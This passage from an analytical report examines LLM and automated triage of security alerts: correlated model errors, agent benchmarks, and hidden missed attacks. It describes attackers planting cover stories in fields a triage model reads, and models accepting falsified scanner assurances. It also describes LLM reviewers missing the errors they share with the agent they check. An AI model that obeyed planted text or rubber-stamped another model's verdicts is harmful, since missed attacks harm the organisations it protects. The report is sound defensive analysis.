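The results also show that voting does not help when most programs in a group share a mistake. One program failed 10,469 tests, which accounts for 218 of the average 387 failures per program. Two sound programs can outvote it. But many programs shared a geometrical mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. When two programs in a group of three shared this mistake, they outvoted the third. The worst groups still failed 419 tests, almost as many as the 429 failed by a single program at the 95th percentile.

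Instead of using majority voting, a SOC could escalate an alert whenever either of two programs flags it. This would catch every attack that at least one of them recognises, but it would also escalate the false alarms from both.

### Language models make many of the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs, including those from different companies, make errors independently, using over 350 models. Their two largest datasets contain multiple-choice exam answers from 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, a platform for sharing models.

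When two models on HELM were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices would have matched a third of the time, since each question had three wrong answers. On HuggingFace, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is neither a value for β nor the share of one model's errors that another also makes. In triage, the only wrong decision on an attack-related alert is to close it, so two agents that both err always agree. A SOC needs to know how often both agents err on the same alert.

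*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) comes closer to this. All 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. If each model had an independent 50% chance of error on every question, the chance of all 37 failing on a given question would be about one in 137 billion. But some questions are much harder than others, which would produce shared errors even without a shared misconception. All 37 models chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 of them did on six more, which the study attributes to errors in the test.

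Choosing models from different suppliers reduces shared errors only modestly. Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 points on HELM. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. An organisation that buys the two best models may therefore get less varied errors than one that buys two mediocre models.

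Shared errors matter when one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This method overrated models that were less accurate than the grader, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake. An LLM that reviews the alerts a triage agent has closed could miss an attack the agent missed for the same reason.

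The same research also gives a good reason to accept shared errors, though. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which companies used language models to rank applicants, whose suitability people had also rated. The companies did best at hiring suitable applicants when they used the latest models, even though these models' errors were more alike than those of models chosen at random. Hiring has no equivalent of getting several chances to catch an attack, so the result can't settle the question for triage, but it does show that higher accuracy can matter more than greater variety.

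In a second measurement, this one from forecasting, Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlation.

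A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent forecasters, where n is the number of forecasters and r is the average correlation:

equivalent number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With three models and a correlation of 0.77, the result is 3 ÷ 2.54, or about 1.2. Spiro gives 1.3. Either way, the second and third models added little. Asking the same model repeatedly is no better. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

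Spiro's error correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share misconceptions. The study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two forecasters know nothing and independently answer about 50% every time, they will be wrong by nearly the same amount on each question. Their errors will be almost perfectly correlated, even though neither copied a bias from the other. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 according to earlier research, but those people were not answering the same 568 questions.

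People may also make the same errors as the models, which learned from text that people wrote. This would be worrying for a SOC that relies on analysts to catch an agent's mistakes. On questions that closed before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters tended to overestimate the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. However, this evidence is weak because the comparison used only five topics, and the correlation was slightly negative for questions that closed after the release.

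Triage is quite unlike exams and forecasts because two agents can reach different conclusions by running different searches. Only tests on alerts can measure how much triage agents' errors overlap. Until a SOC has such a test, it shouldn't multiply two agents' miss rates and present the result as the chance that both will fail.

### Attackers can choose the alert

The calculations so far assume that attackers choose their methods without regard to the defender's weaknesses. That assumption is reasonable for worn-out sensors but not for burglars. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate bias with a team at a shooting arcade whose shots all land in the same wrong place. Anyone who sees the pattern can predict the next shot, and in security that person may be an attacker.

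Suppose one defender misses 3% of attacks at random. An attacker who keeps trying will get through about once in 33 attempts, after triggering an average of 32 escalations. Another defender misses 3% of attacks because of a blind spot, such as automatically closing every login that the user approved on her phone. An attacker who knows about the blind spot can get through on the first attempt and every later one, so the two miss rates are equal only while nobody knows about it.

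A short calculation shows how quickly this matters. Let q be the share of attacks by people who know the blind spot and use it, and let everyone else hit it by accident at the rate m:

miss rate = q + (1 − q)m

If only one attack in ten comes from an informed attacker (q = 0.1), the machine's miss rate rises from 3% (m = 0.03) to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.127, or 12.7%. This is slightly above the analysts' 12% in the earlier example.

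A consistent program is also easier for attackers to study. An attacker can buy the same security product, or try a harmless version of an attack and see whether the account remains usable. If the program always gives the same answer, one successful trial is nearly enough to show that the method works. When an attempt gets past a human analyst, the attacker can't tell whether the method works or the analyst was tired, and the next analyst may react differently. LLM agents that vary from run to run are less predictable than a consistent program but more predictable than human analysts.

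The incentive to look for a blind spot grows with the number of organisations that share it. Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation gives an idea of how much language models' judgements overlap. When 20 companies each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the companies' rankings had been independent, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would have got no interview. Some of the rejected applicants were surely unsuitable, just as some attacks are hard for any defender to notice. But an attacker who finds a method whose alerts one company's agent closes could reasonably expect it to work against others.

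Human defenders have predictable weaknesses too. Attackers can strike at night or on a holiday, or hide malicious code in a signed update, as in the 3CX attack. The calculation above favored the analysts because it kept their miss rate at 12% while attackers exploited the machine. A fair comparison would need a value of q for both the analysts and the machine, which is hard to estimate because attackers don't publish what they know.

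### Two updates that failed everywhere

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers an update that mistook svchost.exe, an essential Windows file, for a virus. On many computers running Windows XP, the software removed or quarantined the file, which made the computers restart repeatedly or lose their network connection. This was a commission error by software acting alone. The software made a wrong security decision and carried it out on every computer that met the same conditions.

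On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its Falcon security software, and Windows computers that loaded it crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, a new detection rule expected 21 input values but the software supplied only 20, and the attempt to read the missing value caused the crash. The case shows how many computers one flaw can affect when a supplier sends the same file to everyone, but it isn't evidence about the accuracy of automated triage, because Falcon had not misjudged an alert.

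Both failures were obvious because computers stopped working, and users complained immediately. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes. If McAfee's update had made the opposite mistake and treated a real virus as a harmless Windows file, the computers would have kept running and customers would have had nothing to report. The flaw could have been just as widespread and lasted for months.

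The CrowdStrike failure is a better argument for testing updates than for keeping human analysts in charge, though people who dislike automation sometimes cite it in support of analysts. The failure was a systematic error that caused enormous disruption but was easy to find, unlike a wrongly closed alert.

### Correcting an error everywhere at once

The best argument for systematic errors is that a single edit can remove them, as it could in the playbook that closes every login approved by phone. Rausand and Lundteigen call such a flaw a root cause, the most basic cause whose correction would prevent the failure and similar ones. No single rule change would fix misses caused by tiredness or distraction.

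A repeated error also makes it easier to find the earlier cases it affected. Once the SOC knows that the playbook mishandles phone approvals, it can search its closed alerts for other logins that involved them. A single random mistake gives an analyst much less to search for.

Whether this advantage outweighs the danger depends on how long the error lasts. If a SOC receives 10 attack-related alerts a month, analysts who miss 12% of them will miss about 43 over three years. Now suppose a playbook has one blind spot, which attackers use to get 2 alerts a month past it, and it misses nothing else. If the SOC fixes the blind spot after three months, the playbook will have missed 6 alerts. It does worse than the analysts only if the blind spot lasts about 22 months or more. A silent miss could last that long, so the case for a consistent machine depends on having some way to discover the alerts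 it wrongly closes.

Some software is also harder to correct than a playbook. A classifier needs new training examples, and the retrained version may make different mistakes elsewhere. An LLM agent might follow an added instruction on most alerts and ignore it on others. In both cases, the team has to retest old decisions as well as the one it meant to fix.

A correction also doesn't always reach everyone. CrowdStrike replaced its faulty file in little more than an hour, but many of the crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to download the new one, so staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the bad file by hand. The 2010 and 2024 failures both began as routine updates, sent through the same channel that suppliers use for corrections. CrowdStrike later said that it would release such files in stages, so that a faulty one would reach a small group of computers first. This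 is a sensible protection against crashes, but a new rule that wrongly closes alerts would pass through the first stage without complaints unless somebody tested it with alerts from known attacks.

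## How do LLM agents miss attacks, and how consistent are they?

LLM agents choose their own searches, so they can miss an attack by searching for the wrong thing or by stopping too early. The most detailed evidence on how this happens comes from ALERT-BENCH, the test that Tsegai and colleagues used to compare AIDA with five agent designs that are more common. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a staged attack, through a SIEM. Each agent received one alert, could search the SIEM for related activity, and then had to close or escalate the alert. The researchers knew which alerts belonged to the attack but did not tell the agents.

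All five designs investigated the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attack-related, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Design | How it decides | Attack alerts missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result | 116 | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Takes a majority vote of three ReAct investigations | 122 | 54.2% |
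| Self-Refine | Criticises and revises its own decision | 115 | 51.1% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers questions that check its decision | 158 | 70.2% |

The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine are derived from other published figures. Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, missed the fewest attacks. Chain-of-Verification missed the most, although it processed more than six times as much text per alert.

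### Closing an alert because a search found nothing

A search can return no records because nothing happened, or because the agent searched the wrong hour or address. The agents often closed the alert either way. ReAct missed 69 of 70 attack-related alerts (98.6%) when none of its searches returned a record, and 47 of 155 (30.3%) when at least one did. Direct-Prompt's miss rates were 80.0% and 27.6%, respectively.

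Across the five designs, agents closed 1,148 alerts without finding any records, and 211 of these alerts (18.4%) were attack-related. Attacks made up 18.0% of the sample, so these closures were no more accurate than closing alerts without reading them.

Empty searches correlate with misses, but they may not cause them, because some attacks may both leave fewer records and be harder to recognise. Still, comparing two designs suggests that the searches themselves matter. On the 120 attack-related alerts for which both designs found records, they escalated similar numbers (85 for Direct-Prompt and 79 for ReAct). ReAct did worse overall partly because it more often ended up with no records. Empty searches explain only some of the misses, since 391 of the 602 (65%) happened after at least one search had returned something.

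The agents also didn't investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it. They made roughly as many searches in both cases, but in four of the five designs, fewer searches returned records before a closure. For example, Chain-of-Verification averaged 1.68 successful searches before closing and 2.55 before escalating. This may largely be the same effect as before, because empty searches lead to closures. Harmless alerts may also have fewer related records to find. None of the designs required more evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, even though closing ends the investigation.

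### When an agent reviews its own decision

Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification let the model correct its own decisions, but both made it less accurate. With Self-Refine, the model changed 95 decisions, of which 16 went from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong. With Chain-of-Verification, it changed 157, correcting 25 and getting 132 wrong that had been right.

The harm was quite different in the two designs. Self-Refine mainly raised more false alarms, up from 8 to 65. On balance it missed only about six more attacks, so the main harm would be the time analysts spend on false alarms. Chain-of-Verification caught 121 attacks before its review and only 67 afterwards, which raised its miss rate from 46% to 70%.

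A likely reason is that the model reconsidered the same evidence without looking for more. Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 changes without retrieving a new record.

### How AIDA separates proposal, challenge and judgment

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA in response to these findings. It has four components that share a record of the investigation, which they can add to but not rewrite:

- The Strategist chooses searches and proposes a decision, citing its evidence.
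- The Executor, which doesn't use a language model, runs the searches and records whether each one succeeded, failed or came back empty.
- The Adversary sees the proposal and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or missing evidence.
- The Judge closes the alert, escalates it or asks for another round of searches.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert. To close one, it needs evidence of a harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete investigation, and an empty search alone is not enough.

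In one example, a user logged in to her mailbox seven times in three minutes from an internal address. The Strategist proposed escalating because the logins looked automated. The Adversary objected that no logins had failed or come from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting could produce the same pattern. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

This design reduced the miss rate to 3.1%, or 7 alerts. AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, and it cost about 11 cents per alert. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, more than any of the five simpler designs. But 18.0% of the alerts were attack-related, so even a perfect agent would have escalated almost as many.

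It is less clear that separating the roles caused the improvement. On a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of them attack-related, the Strategist working alone missed 4 attacks, as many as the full system. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time removing a false alarm. It never stopped the Strategist from closing an alert about a real attack.

The challenge and judgment therefore mainly saved analysts' time. The lower miss rate probably came from how the Strategist investigates. It is told that a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm, that an empty search doesn't show an alert is harmless, and that the alert itself may contain the only sign of a scan. Tsegai and colleagues did not test the effect of these instructions separately. Such a test would have been useful because adding a few sentences to a prompt is much cheaper than running three language-model agents.

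### A test made mostly of web scanning

Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack-related alerts and none of the harmless alerts in the sample. A playbook that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would have missed 5 attack-related alerts (2.2%) and raised no false alarms, a better result than AIDA's. Nobody could have written this playbook without already knowing which alerts were attack-related, and on a real website ordinary visitors cause such errors too. Still, because the attack-related alerts were so similar, the test mostly measures whether an agent recognises someone scanning a website for weaknesses.

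AIDA missed four of the five attack-related alerts that didn't involve web scanning. The four included one of the two alerts about an intruder gaining administrator powers, which is much more serious than a scan. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but the 3.1% figure clearly shouldn't be applied to other kinds of attack. In three of AIDA's seven misses, the log lines differed from harmless ones only in the time and a process number, so the alert alone was not enough to tell whether they were attacks.

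AIDA may also fit this test too closely, because its designers studied the failures on these 1,247 alerts and then tested the new design on the same alerts. They adjusted its instructions on 170 separate alerts, but those came from the same four days and the same attack. A second recorded attack offers some reassurance, since AIDA caught 19 of its 20 attack-related alerts and raised two false alarms among 317 harmless ones. In the one miss, the Strategist searched for a web address, found it only in the original alert, and proposed closing the alert. The Adversary and the Judge agreed.

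*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) found that Gemini models more recent than GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, also missed many attacks. In a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, LLM triage removed 90% of the false alarms it saw but also 31–44% of the attacks. Each of these attacks was left without any alert, even though the model had several chances to catch it. The model missed far fewer attacks when a fixed policy limited which alerts it could close. Canale built both the simulation and the defences, and the results depend on how realistic the simulated attacks are.

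A model that can't search at all may do even worse. *CT0* (2026) tested a security language model on 1.59 million alerts from the same family of recordings as ALERT-BENCH. The model saw only the alert type and rough counts, and had to choose about a quarter of the alert groups for review. It chose 6.0% of the attack-related groups, compared with about 25% expected from random selection and 42.4% from ranking the groups by count.

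### SIR-Bench and its human baseline

An agent built at Amazon Web Services did much better in a different test. For *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) took 129 patterns from the company's records of past incidents and replayed them in controlled cloud accounts. A language model helped produce variations, giving 794 cases. The agent detected 97.1% of the 475 attacks, missing 14, and rejected 73.4% of the 319 false alarms.

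Its miss rate of 2.9% is close to AIDA's 3.1%, but it escalated 26.6% of harmless cases, while AIDA escalated 1.2%. In a SOC with 3,000 harmless alerts a day, these rates would produce about 800 and 35 unnecessary escalations. The comparison is rough because Begimher and colleagues deliberately made their harmless cases look suspicious. Even so, the agent achieved its high detection rate while escalating cases readily.

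They also compare the agent with experienced analysts, who supposedly detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. They cite only "SOC operational data" for these figures, and don't say how many analysts or alerts the figures cover or how anyone established which closed alerts were really attacks. The last omission is the most serious, because an attack that an analyst missed would normally appear in a SOC's records as a harmless alert. The analysts also didn't work on the benchmark's cases. The baseline therefore can't show that the agent detects more attacks than people do. A fair comparison would give analysts the same 794 cases and the same search tools.

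Some of the other published numbers conflict. The rejection rates for the four attack categories imply that the agent rejected 219 of 319 false alarms, or 68.7%, not the reported 73.4%. The agent also supposedly made at least five new findings in 68.4% of attack cases but at least three in only 64.6%, which is impossible. The detection rate does match its breakdown, which adds up to 14 misses. But the team was testing its own agent on its own benchmark and had not yet released the cases, so outsiders couldn't check the results.

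### CORTEX and AACT: where the miss rates come from

In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) tested a group of cooperating agents on several thousand investigations from real SOCs. Four of the seven researchers work for Fluency Security, a security vendor. The team defines a measure of how many serious alerts the system catches but never publishes the result.

They do publish an F1 score of 0.78 for alerts that needed action. F1 combines recall (the share of those alerts the system caught) with precision (the share of its escalations that were right):

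F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With perfect precision, an F1 of 0.78 would mean a recall of 0.64, so CORTEX's miss rate could be as high as 36%. Its "false-positive rate" is 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. But Wei and colleagues describe this as a rate among alerts the system judged not to need action, which, taken literally, would count wrongly closed alerts instead of false alarms.

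CORTEX's published instructions have an obvious blind spot. Language models gather and interpret the evidence, but fixed rules then determine many of the decisions. For commands run through PowerShell, a Windows administration tool, the rule escalates an alert only if the command is malicious and the user is an administrator. If the intruder in the Leeds accountant's account ran a malicious PowerShell command, this rule would not escalate it unless she had administrator rights. Another part of the system might still escalate the alert, but an LLM agent can make the same error repeatedly, as a playbook does.

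AACT, a trained classifier rather than an LLM agent, has been used on a much larger scale. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) report in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* that it processed about 3.1 million alerts in six months at the security company Sophos. It closed 61% of them, with a reported miss rate of 1.36%.

AACT learns from analysts' triage. If an analyst places an alert in an investigation, the classifier learns to treat similar alerts as serious. If not, Sophos immediately labels the alert harmless. A miss rate based on these labels measures how often the classifier closes alerts that analysts would have investigated. It does not count attacks whose alerts the analysts themselves closed.

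The classifier's real miss rate could be much higher than the rate measured against analysts' labels. Suppose analysts miss 12% of attack-related alerts, and the classifier closes every alert they would close plus 1.36% of the attack-related alerts they would catch. Its real miss rate is then 1 − 0.88 × 0.9864, or 13.2%. The classifier could do better than this by escalating some attacks that analysts miss, but these labels would count each one as a false alarm.

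AACT's inputs include how analysts recently handled similar alerts. This lets it respond quickly when they confirm that an account is compromised, but it can also make mistakes persist. If analysts wrongly close a series of alerts, the next similar one looks more harmless.

### Does the same alert get the same verdict?

The SIR-Bench results are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations between 1 and 3 percentage points. The overall rates therefore vary little between runs, but the verdict on an individual alert could still change. The agent might miss the same 14 attacks in every run or a different 14 each time.

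Suppose each of the 475 attacks has an independent 2.9% chance of slipping past the agent in each run. The standard deviation of the miss rate is then:

√(0.029 × 0.971 ÷ 475) ≈ 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points

The average would look steady, yet over ten runs the agent would miss about a quarter of the attacks at least once (1 − 0.971¹⁰ ≈ 0.25). The same calculation for false alarms gives a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The published spread is therefore about as large as independent random verdicts would produce. If every verdict had stayed the same, the spread would have been zero, so some verdicts probably changed, but Begimher and colleagues don't report how many.

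Whether a second run is worth paying for depends on how random the misses are. If each run misses attacks at random, escalating every alert that either run flags would cut the miss rate from 2.9% to about 0.08%. A second run would catch no more attacks if both runs always miss the same ones.

ALERT-BENCH can't separate these possibilities because each design investigated each alert only once. It does offer a small example of how totals hide disagreement. On the subset of 300 alerts, AIDA had the same number of misses and false alarms with GPT-4.1 as with a small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, but the two versions disagreed on two alerts. Measuring consistency properly would require repeated decisions on the same frozen evidence, the kind of experiment that is also missing for analysts.

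Some variation comes from sampling. An LLM writes one word or part of a word at a time, choosing from several possible continuations. A setting called temperature controls how often it chooses less likely ones. ALERT-BENCH used a temperature of 0.2 for most designs and 0.7 for Self-Consistency, whose vote needs some variety. At a temperature of 0, the model should always choose the most likely continuation, but *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) points out that answers can still vary. In an agent, a small difference early in a run can change the result. One run might look at the accountant's mailbox first and find the forwarding rule, while another searches for the Brazilian address, finds nothing and closes the alert.

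Verdicts can also change when the supplier updates the model. Liu and Gao warn that a model without a date in its name may change under the same name, so they used dated versions where they could. An update can shift many verdicts in the same direction at once, whereas sampling changes scattered verdicts.

AIDA's results can depend heavily on which model it uses. With the same alerts and instructions, Llama 3.1 8B caught 5 of 54 attacks, while Gemma 4 31B caught all 54 but raised 31 false alarms. An update to one supplier's model would presumably change the results less than switching to another model. A SOC would still need to repeat its tests after the update, because it measured the earlier miss rate on the old model.

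### How far do the five designs share their errors?

All five simpler designs in ALERT-BENCH missed 26 of the 225 attack-related alerts, and all five caught another 32. They disagreed on the remaining 167, almost three-quarters of the total. If their errors were independent, multiplying their individual rates shows that all five would miss about 9 alerts and all five would catch about 4. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, those numbers would be 91 and 67, so the designs share some errors, but far from all of them.

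A rule that escalates an alert when any of the five designs flags it would catch 199 attack-related alerts and miss the other 11.6%, compared with 40.4% missed by the best single design. It would also escalate 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. AIDA did better on both measures, with 7 misses and 12 false alarms.

Some of the disagreement between designs may be due to chance. Each design ran only once per alert, so we can't tell whether five runs of ReAct would have disagreed almost as often. The designs also share a single model, so these numbers don't show how much errors would overlap between agents from different suppliers. Most of the 26 alerts that all five missed were detectable, since AIDA caught 23 of them using the same model and search tools.

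### Language models that trust a scanner too much

Liu and Gao tested whether language models show something like automation bias when they look for vulnerabilities with the help of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. They tested 11 model configurations from four suppliers on 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each consisting of a vulnerable version and its repaired version.

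The model received the code and notes from the analyser, some of which the researchers had falsified. A false assurance claimed that a vulnerable function contained a safety check that was missing. For example, a note might say that line 12 checks a number before the program uses it, when line 12 only ends the function. A false alarm claimed that a repaired function lacked a check it had. The model could discover either error by reading the code.

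False assurances did more harm than false alarms. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerabilities when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. In a later test of seven more models, the detection rates of four fell by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any configuration. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

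Some models call nearly everything vulnerable, which leaves a false alarm little room to change their verdicts. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts toward its own claim, compared with true notes:

- assurance shift = P(safe, given a false assurance) − P(safe, given true notes)
- alarm shift = P(vulnerable, given a false alarm) − P(vulnerable, given true notes)
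- asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

Across the seven later models, the average asymmetry was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24. The researchers decided on this analysis before running those models but published the plan only afterwards. Kimi-k2.6 was an exception to the effect. It called most functions vulnerable and hardly responded to either kind of false note.

The models seem able to detect false assurances but often don't check them. In its answers, Deepseek-chat disputed at least 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When told in a separate prompt to check every claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. This resembles a commission error by an analyst who could have found the contrary evidence but accepted the tool's reassurance.

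Telling the model to be careful did not reliably solve the problem. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised detection by 18 points on the original functions but by only 7 points on new ones, and the smaller gain could have been chance. Checking the claims in a separate step and showing the model which ones were false worked better. On 300 new pairs, this method raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The gain for a second model was half as large and not statistically significant.

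Auditing code is different from triaging alerts, and the researchers invented the false notes instead of collecting real scanner errors. But a triage agent also receives many assurances, such as "known device" or "approved travel", and each gives it a reason to stop looking. Canale found a related weakness in simulated triage, where the model closed even more attacks when attackers wrote cover stories into fields they controlled, although its instructions told it not to trust any field.

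## Why do wrongly closed alerts stay unseen, and how can they be measured?

Tsegai and colleagues could count AIDA's seven misses because they replayed a staged attack and knew which alerts belonged to it. A SOC doesn't know which of its own alerts belong to attacks, and in its daily work it mostly learns about only one kind of mistake, which is acting against legitimate users. If software wrongly disables the Leeds accountant's account while she is on holiday in Brazil, she will soon phone the help desk. But the SOC may not hear about a wrongly closed alert about an intruder in her account until a customer's payment goes to the wrong bank, because she has no reason to call.

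Suppose a SOC receives 100,000 alerts a month, 100 of them related to attacks. Its software misses 20 of those 100 and escalates 10% of the harmless alerts.

| | Closed | Escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-related | 20 | 80 |
| Harmless | 89,910 | 9,990 |

The software was right about 89,910 of the 89,930 alerts it closed, a negative predictive value of 99.98%, but it missed a fifth of the attack-related alerts. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the alerts it escalated were related to attacks. Ndichu and colleagues link this problem to Axelsson's work on the base-rate fallacy, which showed that even a very accurate detector produces many false alarms when attacks are rare.

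The analysts want fewer false alarms, so suppose the team adjusts the software in a way that halves them but doubles misses to 40. The analysts have 5,015 fewer alerts to investigate, and the negative predictive value falls only to 99.96%. The change looks like a success to everyone in the SOC, even though the software now misses twice as many attack-related alerts.

### Selective labels

A SOC usually learns whether an alert was a real threat only if somebody investigates it. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart disease, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it in 2017. Verification bias is a closely related, older problem in medicine. If doctors send only some patients for a definitive test after an initial one, those patients' results can make the initial test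 look more or less accurate than it is.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) defines the problem as follows, where Y* is the true answer, D is the decision and Y is the recorded answer:

- Y = Y* if D = 1
- Y = missing if D = 0

For an alert, D = 1 means that somebody investigated it, just as for a loan it means that the bank lent the money and can later see whether the borrower repaid it.

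A SOC's records can be worse than this, because they may mark an alert "harmless" where the definition leaves the label blank. Sophos does this for its AACT classifier when analysts don't place an alert in an investigation. In the monthly example, such records would show 80 attack-related alerts, all escalated, so the miss rate would be zero. Excluding the closed alerts would also give zero, because the software escalated all the others. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a paper on predicting patients' recovery, likewise warns that scoring a model only on labelled cases can give biased results.

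Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of cases. But a SOC that has never investigated a foreign login approved by the user's phone has no such cases to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. They suggest using cases on which experts decide consistently. This seems risky in triage, because experts can be consistently wrong, as two of Kersten and colleagues' interns were about the JA3 alert.

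Wrongly closed alerts are easier to measure when some analysts are stricter than others. If the SOC assigns alerts at random, the extra alerts that a stricter analyst escalates give some idea of what a more lenient colleague is closing. Researchers have built evaluation methods on such differences between decision-makers. A program that treats similar alerts identically removes these differences, so its wrongly closed alerts are harder to find. The SOC could restore some variation by escalating a small random share of the alerts that the program would close.

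### How retraining can preserve a blind spot

Wrongly closed alerts that go unnoticed do more damage when software learns from those decisions. Wei and colleagues note that earlier triage systems typically learned from analysts' past decisions, and many SOCs retrain such systems as new decisions accumulate.

Suppose that all 20 missed alerts in the example are foreign logins approved by phone, and that the SOC receives 400 alerts of this type a month. One in 20 of them is then attack-related, which is 50 times the overall rate. The classifier closes all 400, and the SOC stores them as harmless. After a year, the training data contain 4,800 of these alerts, all labeled harmless, although 240 were attack-related. Retraining on them increases the classifier's confidence that alerts of this type are harmless.

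*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) describes a similar loop in software that assigns police patrols. Officers find crime where they are sent, their arrests update the software, and it sends them back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. Reports from residents weaken the loop but can't remove it on their own. Reports from users would probably have a similarly limited effect in a SOC. If victims report one of the 20 phone-approved attacks each month, the recorded attack rate will be 1 in 400 when the true rate is 1 in 20.

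LLM agents can also learn from past decisions. *REFINE* (2026), from researchers at Baidu and East China Normal University, describes an agent that revises its triage instructions when they diverge from how the SOC handles alerts. This should help when a company's priorities change or analysts overrule the agent, but it can't correct a wrong closure that nobody re-examined.

### Why a random review finds so little

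The obvious check is to review some closed alerts at random. In the example, 20 of the 89,930 closed alerts are misses, or about 1 in 4,500. If analysts review r of them, the chance that their sample includes at least one miss is approximately:

1 − (1 − r/89,930)^20

For 300 reviews, about ten a day, the chance is only 6.5%. The table also gives the largest number of misses that would be plausible, at 95% confidence, if the reviewers found none. Its figures assume that reviewers recognise every miss they see, and the miss rate is calculated using the 80 attack-related alerts that the software caught.

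| Random reviews | Chance of including a miss | Misses still plausible if none found | Miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6.5% | 890 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 270 | 77% |
| 5,000 | 68% | 52 | 40% |
| 12,500 | 95% | 20 | 20% |

A review of 300 closures that finds no misses therefore can't rule out even a 90% miss rate. A sample needs about 12,500 closures to have a 95% chance of including a miss. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 1,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for six or seven analysts. A SOC that reviewed 300 closures a month would need more than three years to review that many, and the software would have changed long before then.

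Random reviews are still worth keeping on a small scale because they can include any type of closed alert, even one nobody thought to worry about.

### Reviewing doubtful closures first

Analysts can find many more misses with the same 300 reviews if they focus on doubtful closures. Suppose 2,000 closures look doubtful because the software was uncertain, its searches found nothing or the alert involved an administrator. If 15 of the 20 misses are in this group, a random sample of 300 from it has about a 91% chance of including at least one miss.

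To estimate the total number of misses, the SOC has to correct for reviewing a larger share of one group. If it reviews 300 of the 2,000 doubtful closures, each one reviewed represents about 6.7, so finding two misses would suggest about 13 in the group. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) used the same kind of correction in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Airport screeners had missed roughly a tenth of the test images, but the study drew a quarter of its sample from the missed images to have enough of them to analyze, then adjusted the results.

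The method fails if the software assigns high confidence to wrong closures. A classifier that has learned to treat phone approvals as a sign that an alert is harmless will not mark those closures as doubtful. If all 20 misses are among them, analysts could review all 2,000 doubtful closures without finding a single miss. Some of the reviews therefore have to cover high-confidence closures, especially those where a mistake would be serious.

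### Giving the alert to someone else

In a blind second review, another analyst receives the alert and its evidence but not the first decision or the reasons for it, so a label such as "employee travel, harmless" can't influence her. The review requires a stored record of what the first decision-maker saw, because the logs may have expired by then.

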